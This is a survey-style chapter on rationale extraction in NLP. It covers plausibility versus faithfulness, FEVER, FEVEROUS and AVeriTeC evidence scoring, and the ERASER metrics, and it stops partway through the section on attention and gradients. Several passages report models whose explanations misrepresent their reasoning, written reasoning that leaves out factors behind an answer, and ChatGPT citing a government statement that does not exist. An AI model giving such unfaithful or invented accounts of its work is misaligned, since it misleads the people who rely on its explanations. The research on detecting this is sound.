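# Rationale Extraction: Explaining Language Model Outputs by the Text That Supports Them

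## What a rationale is and the two things it can show

Rationale extraction is a task in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. A program reads a text and produces an output, such as a "positive" or "negative" label for a review, or the answer to a question. Rationale extraction selects the words or sentences in the text that support the output, and this selection is called the rationale. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of test data for the task, defines rationales as "snippets that support outputs". *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) defines a rationale as the part of the input responsible for the prediction. Supporting an output is different from being responsible for it, and much of the difficulty in this field comes from that difference.

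Today the program is a model, whose behaviour comes from examples rather than written rules. Developers give it thousands of correctly labelled reviews, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs mostly match the labels. Given a new review, the trained model returns a probability for each label, perhaps 0.95 for "negative" and 0.05 for "positive", and the more likely label is its prediction. The model gives no reason for the prediction. The numbers inside it can be inspected, but there are often millions or billions of them, and they are not organized by sentence.

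Take an invented film review of four sentences:

1. The lighting is lovely.
2. The plot makes no sense.
3. My friend liked the music.
4. I wanted to leave after an hour.

The right label is negative. Sentences 2 and 4 are each enough to justify it, while sentences 1 and 3 contain mild praise, in one case second-hand. A reader could reasonably highlight sentence 2, sentence 4, or both. Either one alone is a minimal rationale, and the two together are the complete rationale. A model reads the review as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a rationale consists of one or more spans, which are continuous stretches of text from a few words to several sentences long.

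### Highlights as teaching material

People produced the first rationales of this kind to help train models, not to explain them. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted better classifiers (models that assign labels) from fewer labelled documents. A label alone gives a model little information, since any of several hundred words in a review could be responsible for it. So they asked their annotators, the people who label the data, to also highlight the phrases that had significantly influenced their judgement.

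They worked with 2,000 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half of them positive. One author marked about eight or nine phrases in each of 1,800 reviews. For a negative review, the guidelines asked for words that would tell someone not to see the film, and added, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." This sensibly saved time, but it left the marks deliberately incomplete, which is a problem when other researchers treat them as the full set of correct answers.

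From each marked review the team then built what they called contrast examples, by deleting one highlight at a time. If an annotator had marked sentences 2 and 4 of the film review above, there would be two contrast examples, one without the plot complaint and one without the wish to leave. Each is still a negative review, but a good classifier should be less sure of it. The classifier in question was a support vector machine. It turns a review into a list of numbers *x* that records which words occur, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results; the sign of the sum *w·x* gives the label. Write *y* for the correct label (+1 or −1) and *v* for the contrast example. Training then imposes the extra demand

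*y* (*w·x* − *w·v*) ≥ *μ*

with a penalty for each violation. Deleting a highlight, in other words, has to weaken the case for the correct label by at least the margin *μ*. With the largest training set, this raised accuracy on 200 unseen reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removes about a third of the errors.

Two other results from the same experiments are more relevant here than the main one. Classifiers trained on reviews with the highlights removed did worse than those trained on full reviews, so the highlights contained much of the useful information. But classifiers trained on only the highlights did even worse, so much of the text that the annotator had not highlighted was evidently useful too.

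People also didn't entirely agree on which text supports which label. In a smaller comparison of four annotators, the one who marked the fewest phrases averaged about five per review and the one who marked the most averaged about eleven, though over 90% of the first annotator's phrases overlapped with someone else's. One reviewer wrote "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". One annotator marked this as support for a positive label, and another marked part of it as support for a negative one.

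The word "rationale" comes from this work and is still in use, though it fits a person better than a program. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue against its wide use because it implies that the text was selected with a human sort of intent, which the model may not have. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets with human explanations, prefer "highlights" and note that researchers in fact checking say "evidence".

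### Support and use

When an annotator labels a review and highlights the phrases that swayed her, the highlights show both which text supports the label and which text led her to choose it. When a model supplies both the label and the highlights, these become separate questions. Anyone can judge which text supports the label by reading the review, without knowing anything about the model. But which text the model used depends on what happened inside it, and that can't be determined from the review alone.

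Suppose that most reviewers in the training data who mentioned a friend happened to dislike the film. A model trained on those reviews labels our example negative because of the word "friend" in sentence 3. Changing "friend" to "sister" flips the prediction to positive, while deleting sentence 2 has no effect. If the system displays sentence 2 as its rationale, readers will accept it because the label is right and the sentence supports it, but they will wrongly conclude that the model relied on that sentence. If the system displays sentence 3 instead, it shows the text that determined the prediction, but readers will be baffled because that sentence contains praise.

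The two qualities are usually called plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) made a similar distinction earlier, calling explanations "descriptive" if they stay as close to the model as their format allows and "persuasive" if they give up some of that closeness to suit the user. For extracted text, the definitions can be narrower. A rationale is plausible to the extent that it agrees with what people would mark or accept as support, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the text the model relied on. Even a perfectly faithful rationale shows only which text the model used, not how the model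 used it.

So the display of sentence 2 was plausible but unfaithful, and the display of sentence 3 was faithful but implausible. The plausible but unfaithful case is more worrying because it gives the reader no reason for suspicion. Jacovi and Goldberg's paper on social attribution describes a hypothetical model that classifies an invented review, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short", as negative because "Iran" was associated with negative reviews in training. If "Hawaii" replaced "Iran", the prediction would be positive. People are reluctant to give "Iran" as a reason, so a system that has learned to imitate human highlights will display "disappointed", and the reader will see an ordinary misjudgement and miss the prejudice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will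 reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against checking faithfulness by asking people for their opinion of rationales. Their reason, which seems decisive, is that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility, and so does overlap with human highlights, as DeYoung and colleagues say of their own agreement scores.

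Explanations can also help people do a task while misreporting what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented how the model reached its answer. Sun's Copenhagen doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), accordingly treats usefulness to the reader as a third quality, called utility. Her comparisons of different kinds of highlight also suggest that plausibility and faithfulness can conflict in practice. Pairs of linked spans did best on most measures, but they showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotations and one standard test of faithfulness.

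The remaining option is to experiment on the model itself. One can delete the rationale and see whether the prediction weakens, or keep only the rationale and see whether the prediction survives. The ERASER scores do both, and the deletion test borrows Zaidan's contrast examples. Such experiments assume that the parts of an input contribute to the model's decision independently of each other, which Jacovi and Goldberg state as an assumption but don't endorse. This assumption fails for the film review if a sensible model responds to either complaint. Deleting only sentence 2 may leave the prediction in place because of sentence 4, so sentence 2 looks irrelevant. But once sentence 4 is gone, deleting sentence 2 changes the prediction.

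Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass every test. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will diverge from its behavior on some input, and a patient critic will find one. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, where an explanation can be faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

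### Quoting the text and writing about it

Instead of selecting text, a model can explain its output in its own words, which lets it include facts that are missing from the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a sentence about a white race dog running on a track, which contradicts another about the dog running around his yard. The written explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Neither sentence states this fact, so no highlight can contain it and the reader has to supply it. Highlighting also cannot justify a label that depends on something being absent, such as a label saying that a comment contains no personal attack. Extracted rationales are easier to test, however, although extraction does not make them faithful, as the "friend" model shows. An experimenter can remove a highlighted sentence from the input and run the model again, whereas, as Sun points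 out, a free-text explanation was never in the input and cannot be removed from it. This difference matters a good deal with large language models, because the reasons they write are very persuasive. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that such text can help to communicate a possible reason or suggest a hypothesis, but denies that it identifies the source of a decision. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects studies in which models' written reasoning left out factors that had affected the answer.

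### When finding the text is the job

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for plausibility. Brinner and Zarrieß observe that work on rationale extraction has concentrated on selections that people find sensible, while work on interpreting existing models has often concentrated on measures of faithfulness, and they designed their method to combine the two. Jacovi and Goldberg, in the paper on social attribution, regard the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem. They argue that someone who consults an explanation wants to understand the decision, not be persuaded to accept it, and that a system built to be convincing works against that reader, most of all when the model is wrong. They compare this to the difference between an innocent mistake and a lie.

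This argument is hard to resist when a highlight is meant to describe the model, but it has much less force when the highlight is evidence about the subject matter. Someone checking a politician's claim wants the sentence in the official record that settles it. If the sentence is there and does settle the claim, she can verify the verdict herself, and it hardly matters to her how the software reached it. *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2021) makes this case for fact checking and question answering. In these tasks, the human highlights mark the information needed to get the answer, so finding it is necessary for a correct prediction and is more than a sign of plausibility.

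*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) supplies some 113,000 questions that require reading several documents, together with the sentences needed to answer each one. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. If a system says that Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim, the verdict counts only if the system also returns the right sentences. The first system, presented in the same paper, scored 31.87% under this rule and 50.91% without it, so on roughly one claim in five it reached the right verdict without returning the evidence that the annotators had recorded.

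Even here, returning the right evidence does not establish that the model used it. Atanasova and colleagues trained a model on a simplified version of FEVER to give a verdict on each claim and select the supporting sentences, and its selections closely matched the human ones. When they gave the model only the claim, it still got 75.7% of the verdicts right, compared with 89.4% with the document, presumably because the wording of many claims reveals the verdict. The model may well use the document when it has one, but giving the correct verdict and selecting the correct sentences doesn't prove that it does.

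## FEVER: evidence as the smallest set of sentences that settles a claim

Zaidan's annotators highlighted whatever had swayed them about a film, but FEVER's had to mark sentences that would settle a claim for a reader who saw nothing else. Thorne and colleagues collected 185,445 claims and had annotators label each one "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info" after checking it against the opening sections of Wikipedia pages. For supported and refuted claims, the annotators also recorded the sentences that justified the label. According to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), which describes a system for writing fact-checking articles, this three-way scheme has since become standard.

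### Writing the claims

In the first of two stages, an annotator saw one sentence, drawn at random from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, and wrote claims that each stated a single fact about the page's subject. The team also showed the first sentence of every page that the source sentence linked to, so that annotators could write more than paraphrases without relying on outside knowledge that might be impossible to check in Wikipedia. For example, given a sentence about India's borders and the linked entry on China, an annotator could write that India shares a border with the world's most populous country.

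Annotators then altered these claims by rephrasing them, negating them, replacing something in them with a similar or dissimilar thing, or making them more specific or more general. For example, "Barack Obama toured the UK" might become "Barack Obama visited France". Most annotators struggled to negate a claim without just inserting "not", so the team redesigned the software to discourage this. The finished claims average only 9.4 tokens.

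### Marking the evidence

In the second stage, an annotator checked the claim, knowing which page it came from but not which sentence. Thorne and colleagues had annotators ask themselves whether, given "only the selected sentences", they would have strong reason to believe the claim or stronger reason to disbelieve it. An annotator who was still unsure had to work out what to add. This tests whether the selected sentences are enough, so a selection can pass however much further support it leaves out.

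One claim in the dataset is that the Rodney King riots happened in the most populous county in the United States. The marked sentence on the page about the riots places them in Los Angeles County, and the marked sentence on the county's page describes it as the most populous in the country. Both sentences are needed to settle the claim, so they form one evidence set, a group of sentences that together settle a claim. About 17% of claims needed a combination of sentences, and about 12% needed sentences from more than one page.

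A claim can also have several evidence sets. The guidelines give the example "George Washington was a soldier, born in 1732". They treat the first sentence of his page as enough by itself, although the version printed there doesn't give his year of birth. They also accept two later sentences together, one about his military command and one about his date of birth. The claim therefore has two evidence sets, {1} and {2, 3}, and each is a minimal rationale.

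Annotators were told to continue down the page after finding one justification, so a claim could have several evidence sets. But when a sentence needed support from a linked page, they had to tick only "the minimal amount of supporting information", and if several entries would do equally well, as in a list of films, they should "just select the first". Inevitably, some valid evidence went unrecorded.

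### How the score works

Write *y* for the correct label and *ŷ* for the system's label. Write 𝔼 for the collection of recorded evidence sets and *Ê* for the sentences that the system returns. A supported or refuted claim then earns

1 if *ŷ* = *y* and some set *E* in 𝔼 satisfies *E* ⊆ *Ê*, and 0 otherwise.

A system gets credit for a claim if its label is right and it returns every sentence of at least one recorded evidence set. For a "not enough info" claim, only the label counts. The FEVER score is the average over all claims.

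The FEVER competition's scoring program reads only the first five sentences a system returns and ignores the rest without penalty. For the Rodney King claim, a system that answers "supported" but returns only the sentence about the riots gets no point. It gets the point if it returns both necessary sentences, even if it adds three irrelevant ones, but not if the second necessary sentence comes sixth. A system therefore doesn't have to return a minimal set of sentences, although FEVER's own evidence sets are meant to be minimal.

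Researchers can use the same annotations to define a different target. For example, *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026), which uses FEVER to study what to keep when shortening a text, defines a claim's evidence as the union of its annotated groups. In the George Washington example, that would be all three sentences. The union is closer to a complete rationale, though it still omits any evidence the annotators didn't mark.

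### What the annotators left out

To measure gaps in the annotated evidence, Thorne and colleagues gave 1% of the data to "super-annotators", experts who searched all of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Ordinary annotators had a suggested limit of two or three minutes per claim. Their precision was 95.42%, the share of the sentences they marked that the experts also selected. Their recall was 72.36%, the share of the experts' sentences that they had marked.

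Most of the low-recall cases were claims like "Akshay Kumar is an actor", for which a super-annotator added 34 sentences. Nearly all of these came from lists of his films, and any one of them shows that he acts. An ordinary annotator who marked only one was following the guidelines, so some of the missing 28% was not overlooked. The marked sentences are a good guide to what supports a claim, but unmarked sentences may also support it.

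Thorne and colleagues examined 961 claims on which their own first system was marked wrong for its label or its evidence. In 210 of them (21.85%), the system had found valid evidence that no annotator had recorded. A system can get credit for finding any one of several evidence sets, but only if annotators recorded the set it found.

### The 2018 competition

The organisers then invited other teams to compete on a reserved portion of the claims. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) report in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* that 23 teams entered and 19 beat the original system. That system had scored 31.87% in the first paper and 27.45% on the competition's test set. The winning team, UNC-NLP, scored 64.21%.

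| Team | Evidence precision (%) | Evidence recall (%) | Correct labels (%) | FEVER score (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UNC-NLP | 42.27 | 70.91 | 68.21 | 64.21 |
| UCL Machine Reading Group | 22.16 | 82.84 | 67.62 | 62.52 |
| Athene UKP TU Darmstadt | 23.61 | 85.19 | 65.46 | 61.58 |
| Papelo | 92.18 | 50.02 | 61.08 | 57.36 |
| Original system | 11.28 | 47.87 | 48.84 | 27.45 |

Recall in this table is the share of claims for which a system returned a complete evidence set. The top three teams had high recall, but more than half of the sentences they returned were not in the annotations. Returning extra sentences was sensible because the scoring did not penalize it. If the annotators recorded one sentence and a system returns it among the maximum of five, the system's precision is only 20%, but it loses no points. A system that returns only its best guess loses the point whenever that guess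 is wrong. The fourth-placed team, Papelo, returned almost no extra sentences, but found a complete set for only half of the claims.

After the competition, volunteers from the teams and three organisers rechecked 618 claims. For claims already labelled supported or refuted, they found 308 new evidence sets, of which 280 were single sentences. They also found that 87 "not enough info" claims should have been labelled supported or refuted, because Wikipedia contained the evidence. A claim's label can therefore depend on how thoroughly the annotator searched. The organisers had deliberately favoured claims that many systems got wrong, so these numbers can't be extrapolated to the whole dataset.

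Requiring one sufficient set is reasonable because the annotations are incomplete. A score that penalised every unrecorded sentence would have penalised many correct ones. However, a system's score does not improve when it finds a second, independent justification or leaves out irrelevant sentences, and a person checking the verdict would care about both.

In UNC-NLP's system, the component that chose the label took both the claim and the selected sentences as input, but a system that ignored those sentences when choosing the label would get the same score if it gave the same answers.

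### Adding tables

*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) extended the task to whole Wikipedia articles, including their tables. Its 87,026 claims average 25.3 tokens, and the evidence for each averages 1.4 sentences and 3.3 table cells. One claim covers the screenwriter of the film *Red Sundown*, the author of the story it was based on, and that author's pen names. Verifying it takes two cells from the film's information box and one sentence from the author's page.

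The score follows the FEVER rule, with a limit of five sentences and 25 cells. Aly and colleagues say they left out precision because their annotations are unlikely to be exhaustive, so measuring it would penalize correct evidence that nobody had marked. Their first system got both the evidence and the verdict right for 18% of claims.

Aly and colleagues also changed what counts as settling a claim. In FEVER, the sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer" does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since she might hold two nationalities. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to choose "not enough info" unless they found something more explicit. Aly and colleagues thought this verdict was forced, and had annotators ask themselves, "Would you consider yourself misled by the claim given the evidence you found?" By that standard, the same sentence is enough to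 refute the claim. Which sentences make up a minimal rationale therefore depends on the standard of proof.

Annotators could record up to three evidence sets per claim, but they didn't always separate them properly. When two people annotated the same claim, one person's evidence was a strict subset of the other's in 27% of cases. Aly and colleagues suggest that some annotators had put repeated information into one set when it belonged in two. If sentences 2 and 4 of the film review in the previous section each justify the label, they should form two sets, and a system needs to return only one of them. If an annotator puts both sentences in a single set, a system that returns only sentence 2 scores zero.

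FEVEROUS reduced one weakness of FEVER, which is that a model can often predict the label without seeing the evidence. A model that sees only the claim gets about 62% of FEVER labels right, while always choosing the most common label would get 33%. On FEVEROUS, Aly and colleagues' claim-only model got 58%, barely above the 56% for the most common label.

### Evidence from the open web

Claims that annotators invent from Wikipedia sentences differ from those that journalists check. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) therefore uses 4,568 claims checked by 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators recorded the evidence as questions with answers from the web, about 2.6 questions per claim. They also had a fourth label for claims with conflicting evidence and for "cherry-picking", where a claim is technically true but misleads by omission.

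AVeriTeC turned FEVER's guideline question into a test. One annotator gathered questions and answers about the claim and chose a verdict. A second annotator, who saw only the claim and those questions and answers, then chose a verdict independently. If the two disagreed, new annotators repeated both steps, and if they also disagreed, the team discarded the claim. This checks whether the evidence is sufficient much more directly than asking an annotator to imagine having read nothing else, but it doesn't check whether any of the evidence is superfluous.

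One of the claims is "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years." The first two answers seem to support it, giving gross emissions of 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472.3 million in 2017. But according to the third, carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018, and the recorded verdict is conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. FEVER's score assumes that once a set of sentences settles a claim, further sentences won't change the verdict. Here the third answer counts against the claim, so stopping after the first two could produce the wrong verdict.

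Scoring is also harder, because many web pages contain the same fact in different words. Schlichtkrull and colleagues replaced exact matching with METEOR, a measure of similarity between two texts based on matching words. Let *Y* be the annotators' question-answer pairs and *f*(*ŷ*, *y*) the METEOR similarity between a returned pair *ŷ* and a recorded pair *y*. The evidence score is

*u* = (1/|*Y*|) · max Σ *f*(*ŷ*, *y*),

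where the sum runs over matched pairs and the maximum is over all ways of matching each recorded pair with at most one returned pair, and vice versa. A recorded pair without a partner contributes zero. If *f* accepted only exact matches, this would be FEVER's recall. The verdict earns credit only if *u* is at least 0.25, and only the first ten pairs count.

People who check the same claim often gather different evidence. To compare levels of drinking across African countries, one annotator might note that South Africa ranked ninth of 53, and another that the average South African drinks 7.1 litres. Both answers may be useful, but they share few words. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second group of annotators gather evidence for 100 claims, its average score against the first group's evidence was 0.22, so competent human evidence would on average fall below the pass mark.

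*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first competition on this data. The winner scored 63%, against 11% for the organisers' own system. But human ratings of how well the returned evidence covered the reference evidence had almost no correlation with the automatic score (a rank correlation of 0.005, where 1 is perfect agreement). One answer that contradicted the reference figures scored well because its wording was similar. Submitting each question three times instead of once also raised the score of the organisers' system by half a point.

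Because AVeriTeC lets systems write their answers, a system can return an answer that its source doesn't support, and the score doesn't measure this. FEVER didn't have this problem because its systems return existing Wikipedia sentences. In the original AVeriTeC experiments, ChatGPT correctly judged a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens to be supported, but its evidence was a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist. For the 2024 competition, the organisers read 20 answers from each of the top four systems, chosen from those that an automatic checker had failed to confirm. The winning system had copied its answers from the sources, and all 20 were supported, compared with 12 of the 20 from the fourth-placed system.

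### Language models as judges of evidence

The 2025 competition, described in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025), replaced word matching with a language model. The model splits the reference evidence into atomic facts, which are small statements that can each be true or false, and decides whether the returned evidence supports each one. Recall is the fraction of these facts that the returned evidence supports. A correct verdict counts only if recall exceeds 0.5, and the model considers only the first ten items of returned evidence. The method can also compute precision, but the organisers left it out to avoid penalising useful background.

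*Ev2R* (2024), which introduced the method, tested it partly on FEVER claims with more than one evidence set, using one set as the reference and another as the system's answer. This is a good test because two sets that share no sentences can both be right. In the 2025 competition, the correlation with human ratings of coverage rose to about 0.40, which is an improvement but still leaves a lot of disagreement about individual claims. The human raters found nearly 80% of the returned evidence mostly or very relevant, yet judged that about two fifths of it covered little or none of the reference evidence. Some of that evidence may have been good but different from the reference.

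The winning score fell to 33.17%, which isn't comparable with the previous year's 63% because the scoring method and the claims had changed, and systems now had to run on one modest graphics processor and average no more than a minute per claim. The winning team had come third in 2024. In *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), it attributes its rise partly to the new scoring method, since it had made no major change to its system.

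In 2026 the organisers moved on to claims that combine text and images. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) again used a language model to measure recall, and also checked that any image in the evidence resembled the reference image. Systems could submit ten items of up to 1,500 tokens each, and the pass mark was a recall of 0.3. The winning team, HUMANE, scored 54.55%, against 11.36% for the organisers' system.

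A pass mark of 0.3 drops FEVER's original requirement that the evidence be enough to settle the claim. If a system returned only one of the two sentences needed for the Rodney King claim, it would score zero under FEVER, because one sentence isn't enough. Under the 2026 rule, its recall would be 0.5 and it would pass. Some leniency is understandable when the reference evidence is only one of several sets that could settle a claim, but a passing score no longer means that the system found enough evidence to justify its verdict.

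The automatic judge's scores for the 2026 evidence also correlated weakly with human ratings of coverage, at 0.31, compared with 0.50 between two human raters. For evidence from HUMANE, a team that submitted only text, the correlation was 0.06. Raters often considered that text sufficient even where the reference evidence included an image.

Cao and colleagues also ask whether the systems used what they retrieved. Some teams had a language model write the questions and answers together, and the model might have drawn on its training instead of the documents. Cao and colleagues therefore compared results on claims published before and after January 2025, when the training data of HUMANE's model ended. HUMANE scored 53% on the older claims and 73% on the newer ones, and they suggest that evidence about recent events is easier to find. Memory is an unlikely explanation for its success on the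 newer claims, because the model can't have memorised fact-checks that didn't exist when it was trained. But only 22 claims were newer, and for the other 330 the test can't show whether the model relied on the retrieved documents or its training data.

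## ERASER: seven datasets and the scores for judging rationales

The FEVER score does not measure whether a system used its own evidence. DeYoung and colleagues designed ERASER, released in 2019 and published in 2020, to score rationales for both plausibility and faithfulness. They converted seven existing datasets to a common format so researchers could compare methods across tasks. They called their public table of results a "results board" instead of a leaderboard because they did not want to favour any one score.

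### The datasets

| Dataset | What the model has to decide | Average length (tokens) | Unit marked | All evidence marked? |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome | 4,761 | Any span | Only in 125 re-annotated articles |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes/no question about a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | Paragraph | Only in 199 re-annotated test articles |
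| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | Any span, usually a phrase | In all 200 test reviews, after re-annotation |
| FEVER | Whether a Wikipedia page supports or refutes a claim | 327 | Sentence | Yes, more or less |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right | 303 | Sentence | Yes, more or less |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers to a common-sense question is right | 28 | Word or phrase | Yes, more or less |
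| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | Word | Yes, more or less |

The film reviews come from Zaidan's dataset. DeYoung and colleagues cut FEVER to about 110,000 claims by removing the "not enough info" claims and every claim with evidence on more than one page. These rules exclude the Rodney King claim from the previous section. The model also no longer has to search Wikipedia for the right page.

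The last column gives the team's own judgement, which other researchers dispute. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that the e-SNLI instructions kept annotators from marking all the evidence. When the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second, annotators could highlight words only in the second, and for a contradiction a single piece of evidence was enough. They also cite researchers who expect FEVER's markings to be incomplete, which is consistent with the gaps that FEVER's super-annotators found. They conclude that nobody can reliably judge completeness from a general description of how a dataset was made.

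For three datasets, DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark all the supporting text. Two fluent English speakers annotated the film reviews, spending about five minutes on each. Four medical professionals split the trial reports, spending about half an hour on each. Three crowd workers read each BoolQ article. In the validation data, which developers use to tune a model, the original highlights cover about 7.5% of a film review and the complete ones 19.1%. For the trial reports, the share rises from 1.4% to 4.5%. These percentages come from different sets of documents, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the original annotators left out more than half of the supporting text.

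To measure how far people agree on what to mark, the team used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of tokens on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each marked tokens at random at their usual rate. Suppose two people each mark 20% of a text and agree on 90% of its tokens. By chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%, so kappa is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. In ERASER, kappa ranges from 0.62 for BoolQ and CoS-E to 0.85 for FEVER, with 0.71 for the film reviews. DeYoung and colleagues describe this agreement as substantial or better. But the FEVER value comes from only 24 documents, and for several datasets each annotator is compared with a majority vote that includes their own marks, which raises kappa. The trial reports have no kappa because only one person annotated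 each of them.

### Agreement with human markings

ERASER accepts partial matches between predicted and human spans, because an exact-match rule would reject a span for one extra token, which rarely changes its meaning. It measures the overlap between two spans by intersection over union, the number of tokens they share divided by the number that appear in either. A predicted span counts as a match if its intersection over union with some human span exceeds 0.5.

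If the human span has 10 tokens and the model selects 6 of them and nothing else, the ratio is 6/10 = 0.6, which is a match. If the model selects only 4 of them, the ratio is 0.4 and it gets no credit. From the matches, ERASER calculates precision (the share of predicted spans that match), recall (the share of human spans that the model found) and F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

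ERASER also calculates F1 over individual tokens, which gives credit for every correct token. The 4-token selection has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, so its token F1 is 0.57, while the 6-token selection scores 0.75. Neither the overlap ratio nor token F1 shows whether a selection is too short or too long. A 25-token selection that included the whole human span would have the same scores as the 4-token selection, with an overlap ratio of 0.4 and a token F1 of 0.57.

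Many methods give every token a number for its importance instead of selecting some tokens. Because the result of keeping everything above a cut-off would depend on the cut-off, ERASER tries every cut-off, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. Suppose a method ranks the four sentences of the film review in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, and people marked sentences 2 and 4. Precision is 1 when the cut-off reaches sentence 2 and 2/3 when it reaches sentence 4. The average of the two, 0.83, is a standard estimate of the area. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of text that people marked, so scores from different datasets are not comparable. On the trial reports, a random ranking scores 0.014.

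### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The other scores require running the model again. Write *x* for the full text, *r* for the rationale, *x*∖*r* for the complement (the text without the rationale), and *m*(·)ⱼ for the probability that the model gives to label *j*, the label it chose on the full text. Then

sufficiency = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*r*)ⱼ

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*x*∖*r*)ⱼ

Suppose the rationale for the film review is sentences 2 and 4, the complaint about the plot and the wish to leave. The model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 on the full review, 0.94 on the two sentences alone, and 0.30 on the complement. The sufficiency score is 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01. Lower is better, so this is a good score, and it means the rationale alone produces nearly the same prediction. The comprehensiveness score is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. This is also good, since higher is better for comprehensiveness,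 and it means the probability of "negative" drops sharply when the rationale is removed.

Now suppose the rationale is sentence 2 alone, and the model returns 0.93 for that sentence and 0.92 for the rest of the review, which still contains sentence 4. The sufficiency score is 0.02, almost as good as before, but the comprehensiveness score falls to 0.03. Either score can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the rationale makes the model more confident in its prediction. Neither formula uses the correct label, so a rationale for a wrong prediction can score as well as any other.

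For methods that give each token a number, the result again depends on how many tokens count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues considered using the average length of a human rationale in each dataset, but for their main results they repeated the test with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and averaged. In a film review of typical length, the top 1% is about 8 tokens and the top 50% is nearly 390. If deleting these groups lowers the probability by 0.05, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.65, the plain average is 0.38. The formula in the paper is slightly different:

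(1 / (|𝓑| + 1)) · Σₖ [*m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*x*∖*r*ₖ)ⱼ], for *k* from 0 to |𝓑|

where 𝓑 is the set of five cut-offs and *r*ₖ contains the tokens above cut-off *k*. At *k* = 0 nothing has been deleted, so that term is zero but still counts in the divisor, and the result is 1.90/6, or 0.32.

The scores are still in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, introduces the evaluation of faithful rationales with these two measures, and ferret, a software library, implements the averaged versions. Whether the scores measure faithfulness is contested.

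### Attention, gradients and LIME

DeYoung and colleagues compared three common ways of scoring tokens, and all three work on a model that has already been trained.

The first uses attention, a component of most modern language models. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, written *h*ᵢ for token *i*. An attention layer gives each vector a weight *α*ᵢ, with no negative weights and a total of 1, and adds up the weighted vectors:

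*h* = Σᵢ *α*ᵢ*h*ᵢ

In the simple classifiers considered here, the prediction comes from *h*. Using the weights to score tokens takes no extra computation, but a token with a large weight is not necessarily important. By this stage, the encoder, an earlier part of the model, has usually mixed information from the surrounding words into each vector, so a large weight on the vector for "plot" may reflect the words around it.

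A gradient measures how quickly the output would change if the numbers representing a token changed very slightly. Calculating it requires access to the model's internals. Its meaning is exact only for tiny changes. If a model is already certain that a review is negative because of two complaints, a slight change to either may barely affect the probability.

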